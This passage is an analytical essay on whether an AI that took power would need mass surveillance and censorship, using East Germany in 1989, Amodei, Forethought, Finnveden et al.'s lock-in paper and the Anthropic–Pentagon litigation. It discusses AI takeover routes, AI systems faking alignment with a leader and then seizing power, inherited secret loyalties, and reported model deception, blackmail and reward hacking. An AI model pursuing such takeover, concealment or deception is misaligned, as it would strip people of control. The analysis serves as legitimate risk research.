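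Ten weeks later the Berlin Wall was open. Hungary had opened its border to Austria in September, and tens of thousands of East Germans had left through it. In Leipzig, people had long gathered at St Nicholas Church for peace prayers on Mondays, so anyone who wanted to protest knew when and where to find others. Several thousand people marched on 25 September, about 70,000 on 9 October and more than 200,000 on 23 October.

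The political scientist Susanne Lohmann, in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), argued that people who had stayed at home saw so many ordinary citizens in each march that they learned discontent went far beyond the known dissidents. Karl-Dieter Opp and Christiane Gern surveyed Leipzig residents and found that networks of friends did more to mobilise people than opposition groups did. A list of 2,500 activists would therefore not have helped the Stasi much against these networks.

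Few people expected the East German revolution. Kuran reports a survey, taken a few months after the Wall fell, in which only 5% of East Germans said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution. Another 18% said they had expected one, but not so fast, and 76% said they were completely surprised. People tend to claim foresight after the event, so the real share may have been smaller.

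Western television seems to have done little to undermine the East German regime. *Opium for the Masses* (2009), by Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller, compared most of the country with the area around Dresden, which the signal did not reach. Using surveys from 1988 and 1989, it found that access to West German television made people more satisfied with life under the regime, perhaps because it entertained them. Kern (2011) later found no sign that protest spread faster or further where people could watch it. Dresden's residents could still listen to Western radio, so his comparison tested the effect of television rather than of Western news in general. Still, the results fit the threshold model, because East Germans already knew that the shops were empty but needed to know how many of their neighbours would march.

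This doesn't show that surveillance is ineffective. East Germany had no protest on a comparable scale between the uprising of 1953 and the autumn of 1989. Soviet tanks had crushed the 1953 uprising, but in 1989 Moscow was no longer willing to send them, so protest became less dangerous for everyone at once. The economy was also failing, and people could see from the emigration that others were unhappy and that the state could no longer stop them from leaving. A regime without these problems might have lasted much longer with the same secret police. The case does show that a ruler can know the organisers' names and the public's complaints and still fail to see how close the country is to revolt.

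### Whether a ruling AI would know better

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could largely remove this ignorance. He writes that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, read the world's electronic communications and make sense of them. It might then list everyone who disagrees with the government, even people whose words and actions don't show it explicitly. By following millions of people's conversations, it could detect disloyalty as it formed and stop it before it spread. He is describing millions of copies of an AI far more capable than most experts in most fields, and he presents the danger as plausible, not certain.

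*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) makes nearly the opposite prediction. It treats governments as feedback systems that try policies and need to find out whether they worked. Democracies get feedback from votes, protests and a free press, but autocracies suppress much of it. When an autocrat turns to machine learning as a substitute, his ideology shapes which data the system collects, what goals it is given and how officials interpret the results. The system's output then reflects his own prejudices but appears objective.

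Farrell and colleagues give two Chinese examples of bad feedback that involve little or no AI. At the start of the covid outbreak, officials in Wuhan punished a doctor who had warned of a new illness, and kept reporting no new cases until local political meetings were over. In the campaign against rural poverty, some officials met their targets by moving villagers into city apartments, where many became poor again. They expect AI to make such failures worse. For example, if AI automatically deletes complaints, leaders may never learn that a policy has failed.

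An AI can also mislead itself by watching only the places with the most recorded arrests. Suppose two hospitals have equally many organisers, but police happen to arrest six people at one and four at the other. If the AI then watches only the first hospital, it will record no arrests at the second the following year and conclude that the staff there are loyal. A competent statistician would prevent this by also watching some places at random. A ruling AI that wants accurate information could presumably do the same, so the error need not persist.

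Human officials cause much of the distortion that Farrell and colleagues describe, and a ruling AI could bypass many of them. It could count patients and medicines through its own sensors instead of asking a hospital director who fears dismissal. *Spirals of Delusion* appeared just before chatbots became widely used and mostly concerns systems that learn patterns from narrow sets of data. Later models can read a conversation and detect irony, which weakens the comparison between a ruling AI and a crude classifier.

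Rulers still have difficulty learning what frightened people think, because those people hide it. In a 2013 study, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used people's Facebook "likes" to tell Democrats from Republicans in the United States, and were right in 85% of cases. This supports Amodei's idea that AI can infer views that people have not stated. But the researchers could build and check their model only because many users had openly recorded their politics. In a frightened country, the system would have to learn from people who say they are loyal even when they are not.

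The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a version of this problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using data on Chinese censorship. An AI trained to censor was less accurate when there had been more repression beforehand, because people had already censored themselves. The decline was greater during crises, when people suddenly said what they thought. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but data from freer societies helped. A ruling AI in one country could therefore learn from freer neighbours, but one that governed the whole world would have only old records of how people talk when they are not afraid.

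*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, published a few months after Amodei's essay, goes further and argues that AI can only mask a dictator's lack of knowledge. Local officials underreport trouble when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when they want vigilance, and companies that sell surveillance software overstate its accuracy. These are good reasons to expect an AI-assisted autocracy to deceive itself, but they apply less to a ruling AI that has no human officials below it and doesn't need to buy software. The article's claim that the problem is permanent also seems premature, since its evidence comes from systems much weaker than those Amodei has in mind.

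A ruling AI could still learn from frightened people in several ways. It could use list experiments, though it would be hard to persuade the nurses that an AI that stores every search would keep a survey anonymous. It could announce a pay cut in one town and watch how people react, or compare what people say with how hard they work and whether they try to leave. With microphones everywhere, it might hear things that nobody would tell a pollster. People who learned about the microphones would speak more carefully near them, but few could guard every word for years.

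Even a ruler who knew everyone's opinions accurately could not tell from them when a revolt would start. In Granovetter's square, changing one person's threshold from 1 to 2 reduces the riot from 100 people to one, so a ruler who knew the other 99 thresholds could still be completely wrong about the riot's size. Simulations by Macy and Evtushenko suggest that real crowds are less sensitive to such small changes, and forecasts might be better for a large country than for a single square. But a change in circumstances also shifts many people's thresholds at once, as happened when East Germans realised that the Soviet army would stay in its barracks.

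A ruling AI might not need to predict protests if it could respond to them quickly enough. The Leipzig marches took weeks to grow, and an AI could notice the first few hundred people within minutes, keep news of them off everyone else's screens and offer concessions the same evening. Stopping them by force would take more than information. On 9 October the East German authorities knew where the crowd was and had thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen in the city, but nobody gave the order to shoot.

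## Whether a ruling AI would need people's obedience

Shooting at the crowd in Leipzig on 9 October 1989 would have required a leader to give the order, officers to pass it on, and militiamen from local factories to fire on people who might include their colleagues. Any of them could have refused, and leaders who expect refusals may never give the order. If armed machines had replaced the officers and militiamen, one decision would have been enough. A ruling AI might command such machines, and then it may not need the obedience that surveillance and suppressed information are meant to secure.

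### What human rulers need from people

A human ruler needs people to grow food, run power stations, pay taxes, staff ministries and carry guns. Gene Sharp, who studied nonviolent resistance, argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that a ruler's power comes largely from this cooperation and disappears when enough people withhold it.

A ruler needs some people's cooperation much more than others'. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), call the people whose support keeps a leader in office the winning coalition. In a dictatorship, this coalition can be small enough for the leader to buy its support with money and privileges, but its members are also best placed to remove him. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.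 Coups removed 205 of them (68%) and popular uprisings removed 32 (11%).

So a human dictator has more reason to watch his generals than his nurses. But he can't ignore the nurses, because a large strike shows the generals that he is weak and may force soldiers to decide whether to shoot the strikers.

A ruler who depends on taxes has another reason to care how people are doing. Governments that live off oil or minerals instead of taxes often become less accountable. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes this "resource curse" in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), and expects a similar effect if governments come to draw most of their revenue from AI.

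People can also refuse a particular order while continuing to serve. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel credits the fall of the Berlin Wall to border guards who refused to shoot their fellow citizens. That simplifies the night of 9 November 1989, when the guards had no clear orders and Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing, opened the barrier to the crowd without permission. But his case supports Patel's broader point, because a machine programmed to keep the barrier closed until ordered to open it would have kept it closed.

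### Replacing the people who could refuse

Amodei argues that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate, and that AI would remove this limit. Four tools worry him most. Swarms of armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. AI surveillance could read and interpret all communications. AI propaganda, delivered by a personal assistant with years of knowledge about its user, could persuade many people to accept almost any ideology. The fourth tool is a "virtual Bismarck", an AI strategic adviser that would help a leader use the other three.

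The claim is about surveillance and suppressed information, and propaganda is closely related to the second. The drones, by contrast, could keep a ruler in power even if everyone knew the truth and said so. Amodei also thinks surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without any drones.

A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but Forethought says developers could build AI workers to be loyal to one person from the start. It estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, provided such a system needs no more computation than a brain. The leader would need to automate only part of the army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. If people went on strike after a coup, AI workers could take over their jobs. Patel expects AI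 to make up 99% of the workforce within 20 years, including soldiers and police.

These are forecasts about systems that did not exist when the three works appeared, and Forethought mostly writes about a human leader. But it also describes how an AI could come to rule. If the AI systems that carried out a coup had only pretended to share the leader's aims, the leader might hold power only until those systems took it for themselves. Such an AI would begin its rule with an automated army.

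### A strike that closes nothing

This argument usually serves as a warning that AI could make tyranny worse, but it also undermines the claim that an AI would rule through surveillance and suppression. If machines staff the wards, the nurse's strike won't close them. The ruler then has no reason to hide the walkout in the other city, and it gains little by storing her query or finding out whether her colleagues are angry, because it can restrain people without knowing what they think.

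Even a small reason to monitor people might be enough, however, because surveillance would be cheap. Having a model read everything Americans say or write might cost about $340 million a year. If an uprising would cost the ruler $1 trillion, surveillance would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of one by about 0.03 percentage points. But if machines could end any uprising within hours for $100 million, surveillance would lose money even if it prevented one every year. The case for surveillance therefore depends largely on what people could still do to a ruler with automated forces, and on whether the ruler wants anything from them.

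### While people still run the power stations

An AI might take power long before machines can do everything. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this cost could fall below $1 once factories build robots in large numbers. It adds that robots still need major technical progress before they can match people at every task. Until then, a ruling AI would need human electricians, miners and truck drivers, and perhaps soldiers.

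Partial automation doesn't remove this dependence. Suppose automation cuts a power station's staff from 500 to 20. If the station can't run without those 20, they can shut it down just as the 500 could. They can also agree among themselves more easily, though the ruler can more easily watch them, pay them well or threaten their families.

Early in such a transition, when the ruler still needs most workers, it would have much the same reasons as a human dictator to watch everyone's opinions and hide news of strikes. Those reasons would weaken as machines took over more jobs, until the ruler needed to watch only a few thousand key workers and the people who might influence them. The claim is probably most plausible in this early period, but the period might be short or end before the AI takes power. In several of Forethought's scenarios, the army is automated before the AI takes power.

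### Sabotage and rival AI

People whose labour is worthless to a ruler may still be able to harm it. They could damage a power line, release a pathogen or break into the software that controls its robots. Forethought warns that if one AI project designs most of a country's military systems in a hurry, those systems may share weaknesses, so one method of attack could disable many of them at once.

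A rival AI could be even more dangerous to a ruling AI. Amodei thinks only comparably powerful AI can defend people against the tools on his list. He writes that even if several great powers had such AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own population, because ordinary people would have no powerful AI of their own. A ruling AI would therefore want to prevent people from getting one.

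That calls for different surveillance from the kind that caught the nurse. Building a powerful AI takes a great deal of electricity and large numbers of advanced chips, which Amodei regards as the greatest bottleneck. Only a few companies can make the chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing them. A ruler could watch the chip factories and large data centres without reading anyone's messages. If only 50,000 people in a country of 100 million can get into these sites, the ruler can check them thoroughly and leave everyone else alone.

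The AI would also suppress different information. It would hide chip designs, the files that make up a trained model and methods for making pathogens, but it could let people read whatever they liked about strikes.

Watching only large sites might not be enough for long. Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms cut the price of running models roughly threefold a year. If algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability at that rate, a system that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 400 in five years, few enough to fit in a small building. That system probably couldn't compete with the ruling AI, which would also have improved, but it might be able to help someone design a pathogen. The ruler would then have to watch small workshops and laboratories, and perhaps eventually what everyone does with their hands, as Bostrom's wearable tags would.

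Even then, it would be looking for dangerous acts. It might also read people's opinions to decide whose workshop to inspect first, but a loyal technician who lends out a key could be as dangerous as a rebel. The threat of sabotage therefore gives a ruling AI a strong reason to monitor dangerous capabilities and a much weaker one to monitor beliefs.

### A ruler that wants approval

An AI that needs nothing from people might still want their approval. Amodei includes sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, among the faults that AI systems have already shown. If a ruling AI wanted people to say they approved of it, it would have reason to monitor their opinions, flatter them and hide its failures. It might also threaten them, since frightened people give high ratings too. If it instead wanted the approval people would give with full knowledge, hiding its failures would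 defeat the purpose.

An AI that cared about people's welfare instead of their approval would need to know who was ill, hungry or lonely. That could mean watching everyone, as the benevolent dictator in Tegmark's story does. But fear would make the information less reliable, as it does for a human dictator. The AI would have less reason to censor, unless it decided that some knowledge was bad for people. Amodei imagines AI systems that watch people's every move and tell them exactly what to do and say, so that they live well in some respects but have no freedom or pride in what they achieve.

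The claim is most plausible if the AI has inherited an ideology, as it would from the dying dictator in the 80,000 Hours scenario. If one of his goals was for everyone to revere him, the AI would monitor people for irreverence and delete jokes about him, even if it could run the country without them.

An AI could also spy and censor without a good reason. Amodei suggests that stories about AI rebellion in a model's training data might shape how the model expects to behave. Histories of police states might similarly teach an AI that governments spy and censor, and it could copy them if it ruled. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that a ruling AI would do only what it needed to.

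### What could replace surveillance and suppression

Suppose a ruling AI does need people to comply, at least for a while. It could still get their compliance in other ways.

| Substitute | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Automated force | Robots or drones, factories to build them, and control over both | Someone hacks the machines, they malfunction, or the ruler needs skilled work that threats can't extract |
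| Material provision | Enough output to keep people comfortable without relying on their consent | Shortages occur, or people want things that goods can't supply |
| Persuasion | Regular access to people and some trust in the source | People see that the message is false, or learn who controls it |
| Accepted legitimacy | A widely shared belief that the ruler has a right to rule | The ruler breaks its own rules or fails at something people can see |

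Automated force is the most complete substitute, because it works even on people who are well informed and hostile. It still requires some surveillance to identify whom a drone should follow, but it reduces the need to find organisers early, because a ruler that can clear any square in minutes can wait until protesters gather. Force is much worse at getting people to work well. A drone can make a nurse stay on her ward, but it can't easily detect whether she is working slowly on purpose.

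Providing for people's material needs might cost a ruling AI very little. Amodei has suggested that powerful AI could make economies grow by 10% to 20% a year. At 15%, output would be about 16 times larger after 20 years, so the ruler could maintain everyone's present standard of living with about 6% of it, if the population stayed the same. Human dictators have never had so much to give away. Comfortable people do rebel over religion, nationality or insults to their dignity, but they have more to lose. Material provision also needs little secrecy, since people can easily see whether shops are stocked.

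Persuasion overlaps with suppression, because it works best when people can't hear the other side. Amodei expects that a personal AI that gets to know someone over years would shape their opinions far more powerfully than TikTok, which people already worry could spread Chinese propaganda. In the experiments with chatbots, most of the effect of a single conversation faded within months, so his view holds only if constant contact makes up for the fading, which nobody has tested.

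Of the four, legitimacy takes the least effort to maintain once a ruler has it, because people who think an order is rightful obey it even when nobody is watching. A ruling AI might earn some by governing well or by coming to power through a vote. But by definition no human can overrule it, so it can't offer people the chance to replace it, which is why many people accept governments they dislike. It would also lose legitimacy if people found out that it spied and censored, so legitimacy is the hardest of the four to combine with those methods.

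A ruling AI would probably mix these methods, as human rulers do. If it had both automated force and plenty to give away, monitoring people's opinions and suppressing news would add little to its security.

### Whether suppliers can refuse: Anthropic and the Pentagon

If AI replaces analysts and soldiers, the power to refuse an order passes to the companies that build the AI. A dispute in the United States has tested how effective that power is. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Later talks about wider use of its Claude models collapsed. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

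In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, and barred its contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first moves against Anthropic. The deal doesn't show that OpenAI accepted every use Anthropic had ruled out.

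Patel condemns the designation but thinks the Pentagon had a good reason not to buy from Anthropic on these terms. He compares them to Elon Musk offering the military his Starlink satellite network while reserving the right to cut it off in any war that Congress had not authorised. He argues that no army could depend on such a supplier, particularly when terms like "mass surveillance" are so vague. The Pentagon said the exclusion of mass surveillance was unnecessary because the law already prohibits it. Amodei replied that Anthropic accepted the military's authority over operational decisions and wanted exceptions only for "high-level usage areas". He also said current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

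The two sides disagreed partly about what the law allows. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that it would probably be constitutional for the government to record all conversations in public places, and that AI could now use the recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties. If he is right, a promise to act lawfully would still permit much of what the claim describes. Patel adds that the NSA once justified collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. But Anthropic's position would let a private company decide when an elected government had gone too far. The court rulings described below do not establish that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

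The Pentagon had used two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising it, and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that her permanent injunction covers a law about sabotage by an "adversary", while the second law covers manipulation by "any person".

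On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted evidence of two earlier incidents. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had complained that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. The majority held that the company didn't need to have bad intentions for the designation to stand, and that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of anything Anthropic had said in public. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as writing that "In our Republic" it is for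 the President and the Secretary of War to balance the risks.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery. The firm asks whether the same reasoning would cover a cloud company that threatened to cut off a government over unpaid bills.

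Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. One designation remained blocked and the other remained in force.

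So a supplier can refuse. No court ordered Anthropic to drop its restrictions, and the company survived. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic has said the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the company went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A smaller company might have given in, and suppliers in an autocracy would not have independent courts to appeal to, as Anthropic did.

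A company's refusal also has less effect when the customer can go elsewhere. Patel expects the best models of early 2027 to be capable of running mass surveillance if their safeguards are removed. He expects openly released models to match them by 2028 at the latest. A government could then run an open model itself, since interpreting camera footage doesn't require the most capable AI. The Malian surveillance platform already runs on local models. Patel concludes that laws and political norms would have to prevent mass surveillance, because refusals by companies cannot.

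A ruling AI would not need to buy a model from anyone, so the companies that build AI would have to refuse to cooperate before it came to power. It might still depend for a time on companies that make chips or supply electricity.

### Whether the machines would obey

When Claude refused requests in government offices, it did on a small scale what Jäger did at the Berlin Wall, or at least declined to do what someone asked. Anthropic had trained it to refuse some requests, so it was following one set of instructions over another. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because there will also be pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms. But it fears that leaders will push to weaken those limits, especially in a crisis.

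AI systems also misbehave in ways no one trained them to. Amodei writes that ample evidence shows they are unpredictable and difficult to control. He says the behaviour already seen includes laziness, deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking software environments, and that Anthropic's own models have misbehaved in tests. These examples don't show how often AI systems misbehave.

Testing before deployment might not catch every fault, because models can behave differently in different circumstances. Amodei expects some unwanted behaviour to be focused and persistent, and he thinks it may become more dangerous as models become more capable.

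These faults make a perfectly obedient machine workforce less likely, but they do not protect people the way reluctant soldiers do. A soldier who refuses to fire does less than he was ordered to, while a system that hacks its way to a result does things nobody asked it to do. An army with that fault could be more dangerous to civilians than an obedient one. Refusals like Claude's would protect people only if the system's makers had built them in and nobody had since removed them.

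A human autocrat who relied on such systems would have reason to fear them. A ruling AI might have less trouble if its soldiers and officials were copies of itself with the same aims, but a shared flaw could make them all go wrong at once. Forethought also warns that somebody could build a secret loyalty into one generation of AI systems, which would then build it into the next. A ruler in that position would face the same threat as the dictators in Svolik's count, most of whom fell to insiders. It might direct most of its surveillance at its own machines, checking their messages to one another far more carefully than the nurse's searches.

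## Whether such rule could last for generations

To last for generations, a ruling AI would have to keep its machines loyal and its population quiet year after year. Totalitarian regimes have rarely lasted longer than a human lifetime. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years, the Nazis ruled Germany for 12, and the Communists ruled Russia and then the Soviet Union for 74. North Korea's Kim family has been in power since 1948, longer than any of them.

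### How totalitarian regimes ended

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as causes of the collapse of totalitarian regimes. War is the clearest of the three. Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge all lost to foreign armies.

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan says he thinks the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century could have lasted much longer. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and he could probably have ruled for life if he had listened to his generals, who wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died. Caplan also rejects the idea that communism fell because it didn't work. Stalin and Mao were very secure while they were starving millions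 of people, and the reforms came later, when conditions were comparatively good.

In Caplan's account, the leadership changed. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping largely dismantled Mao's system within a few years of Mao's death. Mikhail Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms, and Caplan thinks the Soviet leadership could have prevented this by considering only hardliners for leader.

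Caplan's main explanation for these changes of heart is that totalitarian states existed alongside freer and richer ones. Senior officials were the most likely to see the difference for themselves, and they lost faith. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and eventually becomes too weak to resist its neighbours. It escapes this dilemma only if no free countries are left, because one totalitarian government rules the world or a few divide it among themselves.

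Caplan doubts that better surveillance would have made much difference. Soviet leaders after Stalin kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Party members who had kept their doubts to themselves ended the system, and he did not expect cameras to reveal those doubts. This part of his argument is weaker than it was in 2008, because an AI that had read an official's messages for 30 years might notice doubts that his colleagues missed. The historical evidence is also thin, since Caplan counts the connected collapses of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation.

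### What it takes to last

If a regime has the same chance *h* of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Small differences in the yearly risk have large effects over long periods.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 25 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 0.6% | almost none |
| 1% | 78% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
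| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

The Khmer Rouge, the Nazis, the Soviet Communists and the Kims have ruled for a combined total of about 168 years, and three of the four have fallen. That is roughly one collapse per 56 years of rule, or a 1.8% risk each year, which would give a regime about a 16% chance of lasting a century. Without the Kims, the yearly risk would be 3.3% and the chance of lasting a century about 3%. Four regimes are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that an AI would have to be much more secure than past totalitarian rulers to last for many generations.

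### The case that AI could make rule permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the strongest case that an AI could be that secure. Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as one regime's rule, that becomes extremely hard to reverse. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that people with AGI could build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years and plausibly for trillions.

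The institution must first preserve its goals. Computers can do this by storing several copies of the same data and using the majority value for each bit. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Storing the copies in different places also protects the data from earthquakes and fires.

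Written goals need interpretation too. A ban on hospital strikes doesn't settle whether a robot that stops work to protect a patient is on strike. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore suggest storing whole minds, such as an AI that has discussed many different difficult cases with the founders. Centuries later, the institution could run a fresh copy and ask it to decide.

The institution must then carry out its goals, which requires AI systems whose goals match what the founders intended and stay that way. Systems that act in the world have to learn, and learning might change their goals. The institution could often reset them to an earlier, well-tested state. It could have less experienced copies check the work of those that had learned more. For an important decision, it could brief several fresh copies in different ways and compare their answers. If some argument reliably changed the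 systems' goals, the institution could train simple filters to recognise that argument and keep it from them, which would be a kind of information suppression applied to its own AI systems.

Finally, the institution must protect itself from destruction. Asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, but nuclear-powered machines could keep running until the dust clears. To guard against people, the institution could assign an AI to watch each person constantly. Finnveden and his co-authors estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching one person would cost $87,600 a year, and watching everyone in the United States would cost about $30 trillion, roughly the country's entire economic output. They note that computing has become between 6 and 300 times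 cheaper per decade in the past, and another decade at those rates would reduce the annual cost to between about $100 billion and $5 trillion.

Finnveden and colleagues find the arguments about preserving goals and preventing disruption solid, but they are less certain that AI systems would stay loyal. They know of no credible objection to total stability, though they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a few million years on Earth, because a ruler could achieve that by stopping all change. Leaving aside contact with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. These estimates mainly concern whether such stability is possible, not whether anyone will create it.

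The argument rests on two assumptions that limit how far it applies to a ruling AI. The first is that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, and the second is that its founders know how to give AI the goals they intend. The paper leaves open whether lasting institutions would be possible after an AI had taken power against its makers' wishes. The argument therefore fits a dying dictator who hands his state to an obedient AI better than it fits an AI that seized power for itself. An AI that seized power could preserve its goals by copying itself, but whenever it built a more capable successor, it would have to work out how to give that successor the goals it intended, which its own makers had failed to do.

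The ruler would not need all this security at the start, because it could protect itself well enough for a few decades and use the time to improve. Suppose its yearly chance of collapse began at 1% and fell steadily, halving every 50 years. It would then have about a 48% chance of never collapsing. If the risk instead stayed at 1%, it would have a 37% chance of lasting even one century.

### How much surveillance and suppression would add

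Suppose a regime run by people has a 1% yearly chance of collapse. War and foreign pressure account for 0.4 percentage points of this, changes of leader for 0.3, revolt for 0.2, and everything else for 0.1. These shares are invented to illustrate how much a ruler gains by removing each cause.

| Causes removed | Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
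| None | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Revolt | 0.8% | 45% | 0.03% |
| Revolt and changes of leader | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Revolt, changes of leader and war | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

If surveillance and the suppression of information ended revolt but had no other effect, they would raise the regime's chance of lasting a century only from 37% to 45%. Most of any further increase would have to come from having a ruler that doesn't die and from military superiority.

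A ruler with automated forces might not need much surveillance even to guard against revolt. Finnveden and colleagues think it would still have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space to found one, but that limiting the spread of ideas would be "much less necessary" than it is for human dictators. They allow two possible exceptions: arguments that might destabilise the ruler's own AI systems, and technologies that might threaten its control, such as better AI.

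Surveillance can't keep a human leader from eventually dying. An AI doesn't age, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents and assassins. How much a ruler gains from not aging is disputed. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao might still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a then unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, finding that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, since many dictators lose power in coups long before old age, and the totalitarian leaders Caplan discusses were unusually secure. Not dying would therefore help an AI most if it had already dealt with the threats that remove ordinary dictators.

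New technologies can also undermine a regime by changing what people value or how they communicate, as the printing press did by helping to spread Protestantism. Suppression is more useful against this threat, because a ruler could ban or control such technologies. Suppression might also become easier with time. The first generation under a ruling AI would remember how people lived before and could tell their children. People born a century later would have only old stories to compare with the AI's history lessons, though they could still notice when the lessons contradicted what they saw themselves.

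### Rivals with their own AI

The assumption that a ruler would have no serious rivals is hard to satisfy. Caplan found it highly implausible that a breakthrough in AI would let one country or bloc subjugate the rest, as Bostrom had suggested it might. He expected modern communications to spread the breakthrough before its inventors could use it to reorganise the world.

Amodei is more worried, because each generation of AI can help to design the next, and a small lead might grow until nobody else can catch up. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the countries that fell behind. He thinks powerful AI might find their submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that detect a launch. If a takeover relied only on surveillance and propaganda, there might never be a clear moment for a nuclear response. He adds that deterrence may still work.

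If no country gets far enough ahead, several autocracies could coexist, each secure at home, as Amodei fears. Competition between states would therefore not necessarily free anyone. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describes a similar world, in which three totalitarian states are permanently at war. Caplan thinks such a world would be more stable than the twentieth century was, because officials in each state would see only misery abroad. He adds that one state might still break up, and that more countries would make it more likely that one will liberalise and make the others look bad.

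However, a ruler that is secure at home can still lose a war. In the example above, a ruler that had eliminated revolt and changes of leader but still faced foreign enemies would have a 61% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. Amodei's point therefore better supports the idea that repression could be widespread and hard to overthrow than the idea that any particular regime would be permanent.

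Rivals would also make it dangerous to stop all change, which is the safest way to keep an AI's goals fixed. A ruler that froze its technology would fall behind, as Caplan's isolated states did. To keep up, it would have to repeatedly build better AI systems, and any of them might have slightly different goals.

Free neighbours would be a source of news as well as a military threat. In Caplan's account, news from abroad weakened rulers by demoralising their officials, which would not affect an AI that employed none. But news could still affect people whose work the AI needed. For example, a nurse who learned that hospitals across the border were better staffed would have a new reason to strike or leave. Suppressing news would therefore be useful for as long as the AI had both free neighbours and human workers.

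### Shared flaws, drifting goals and surprises

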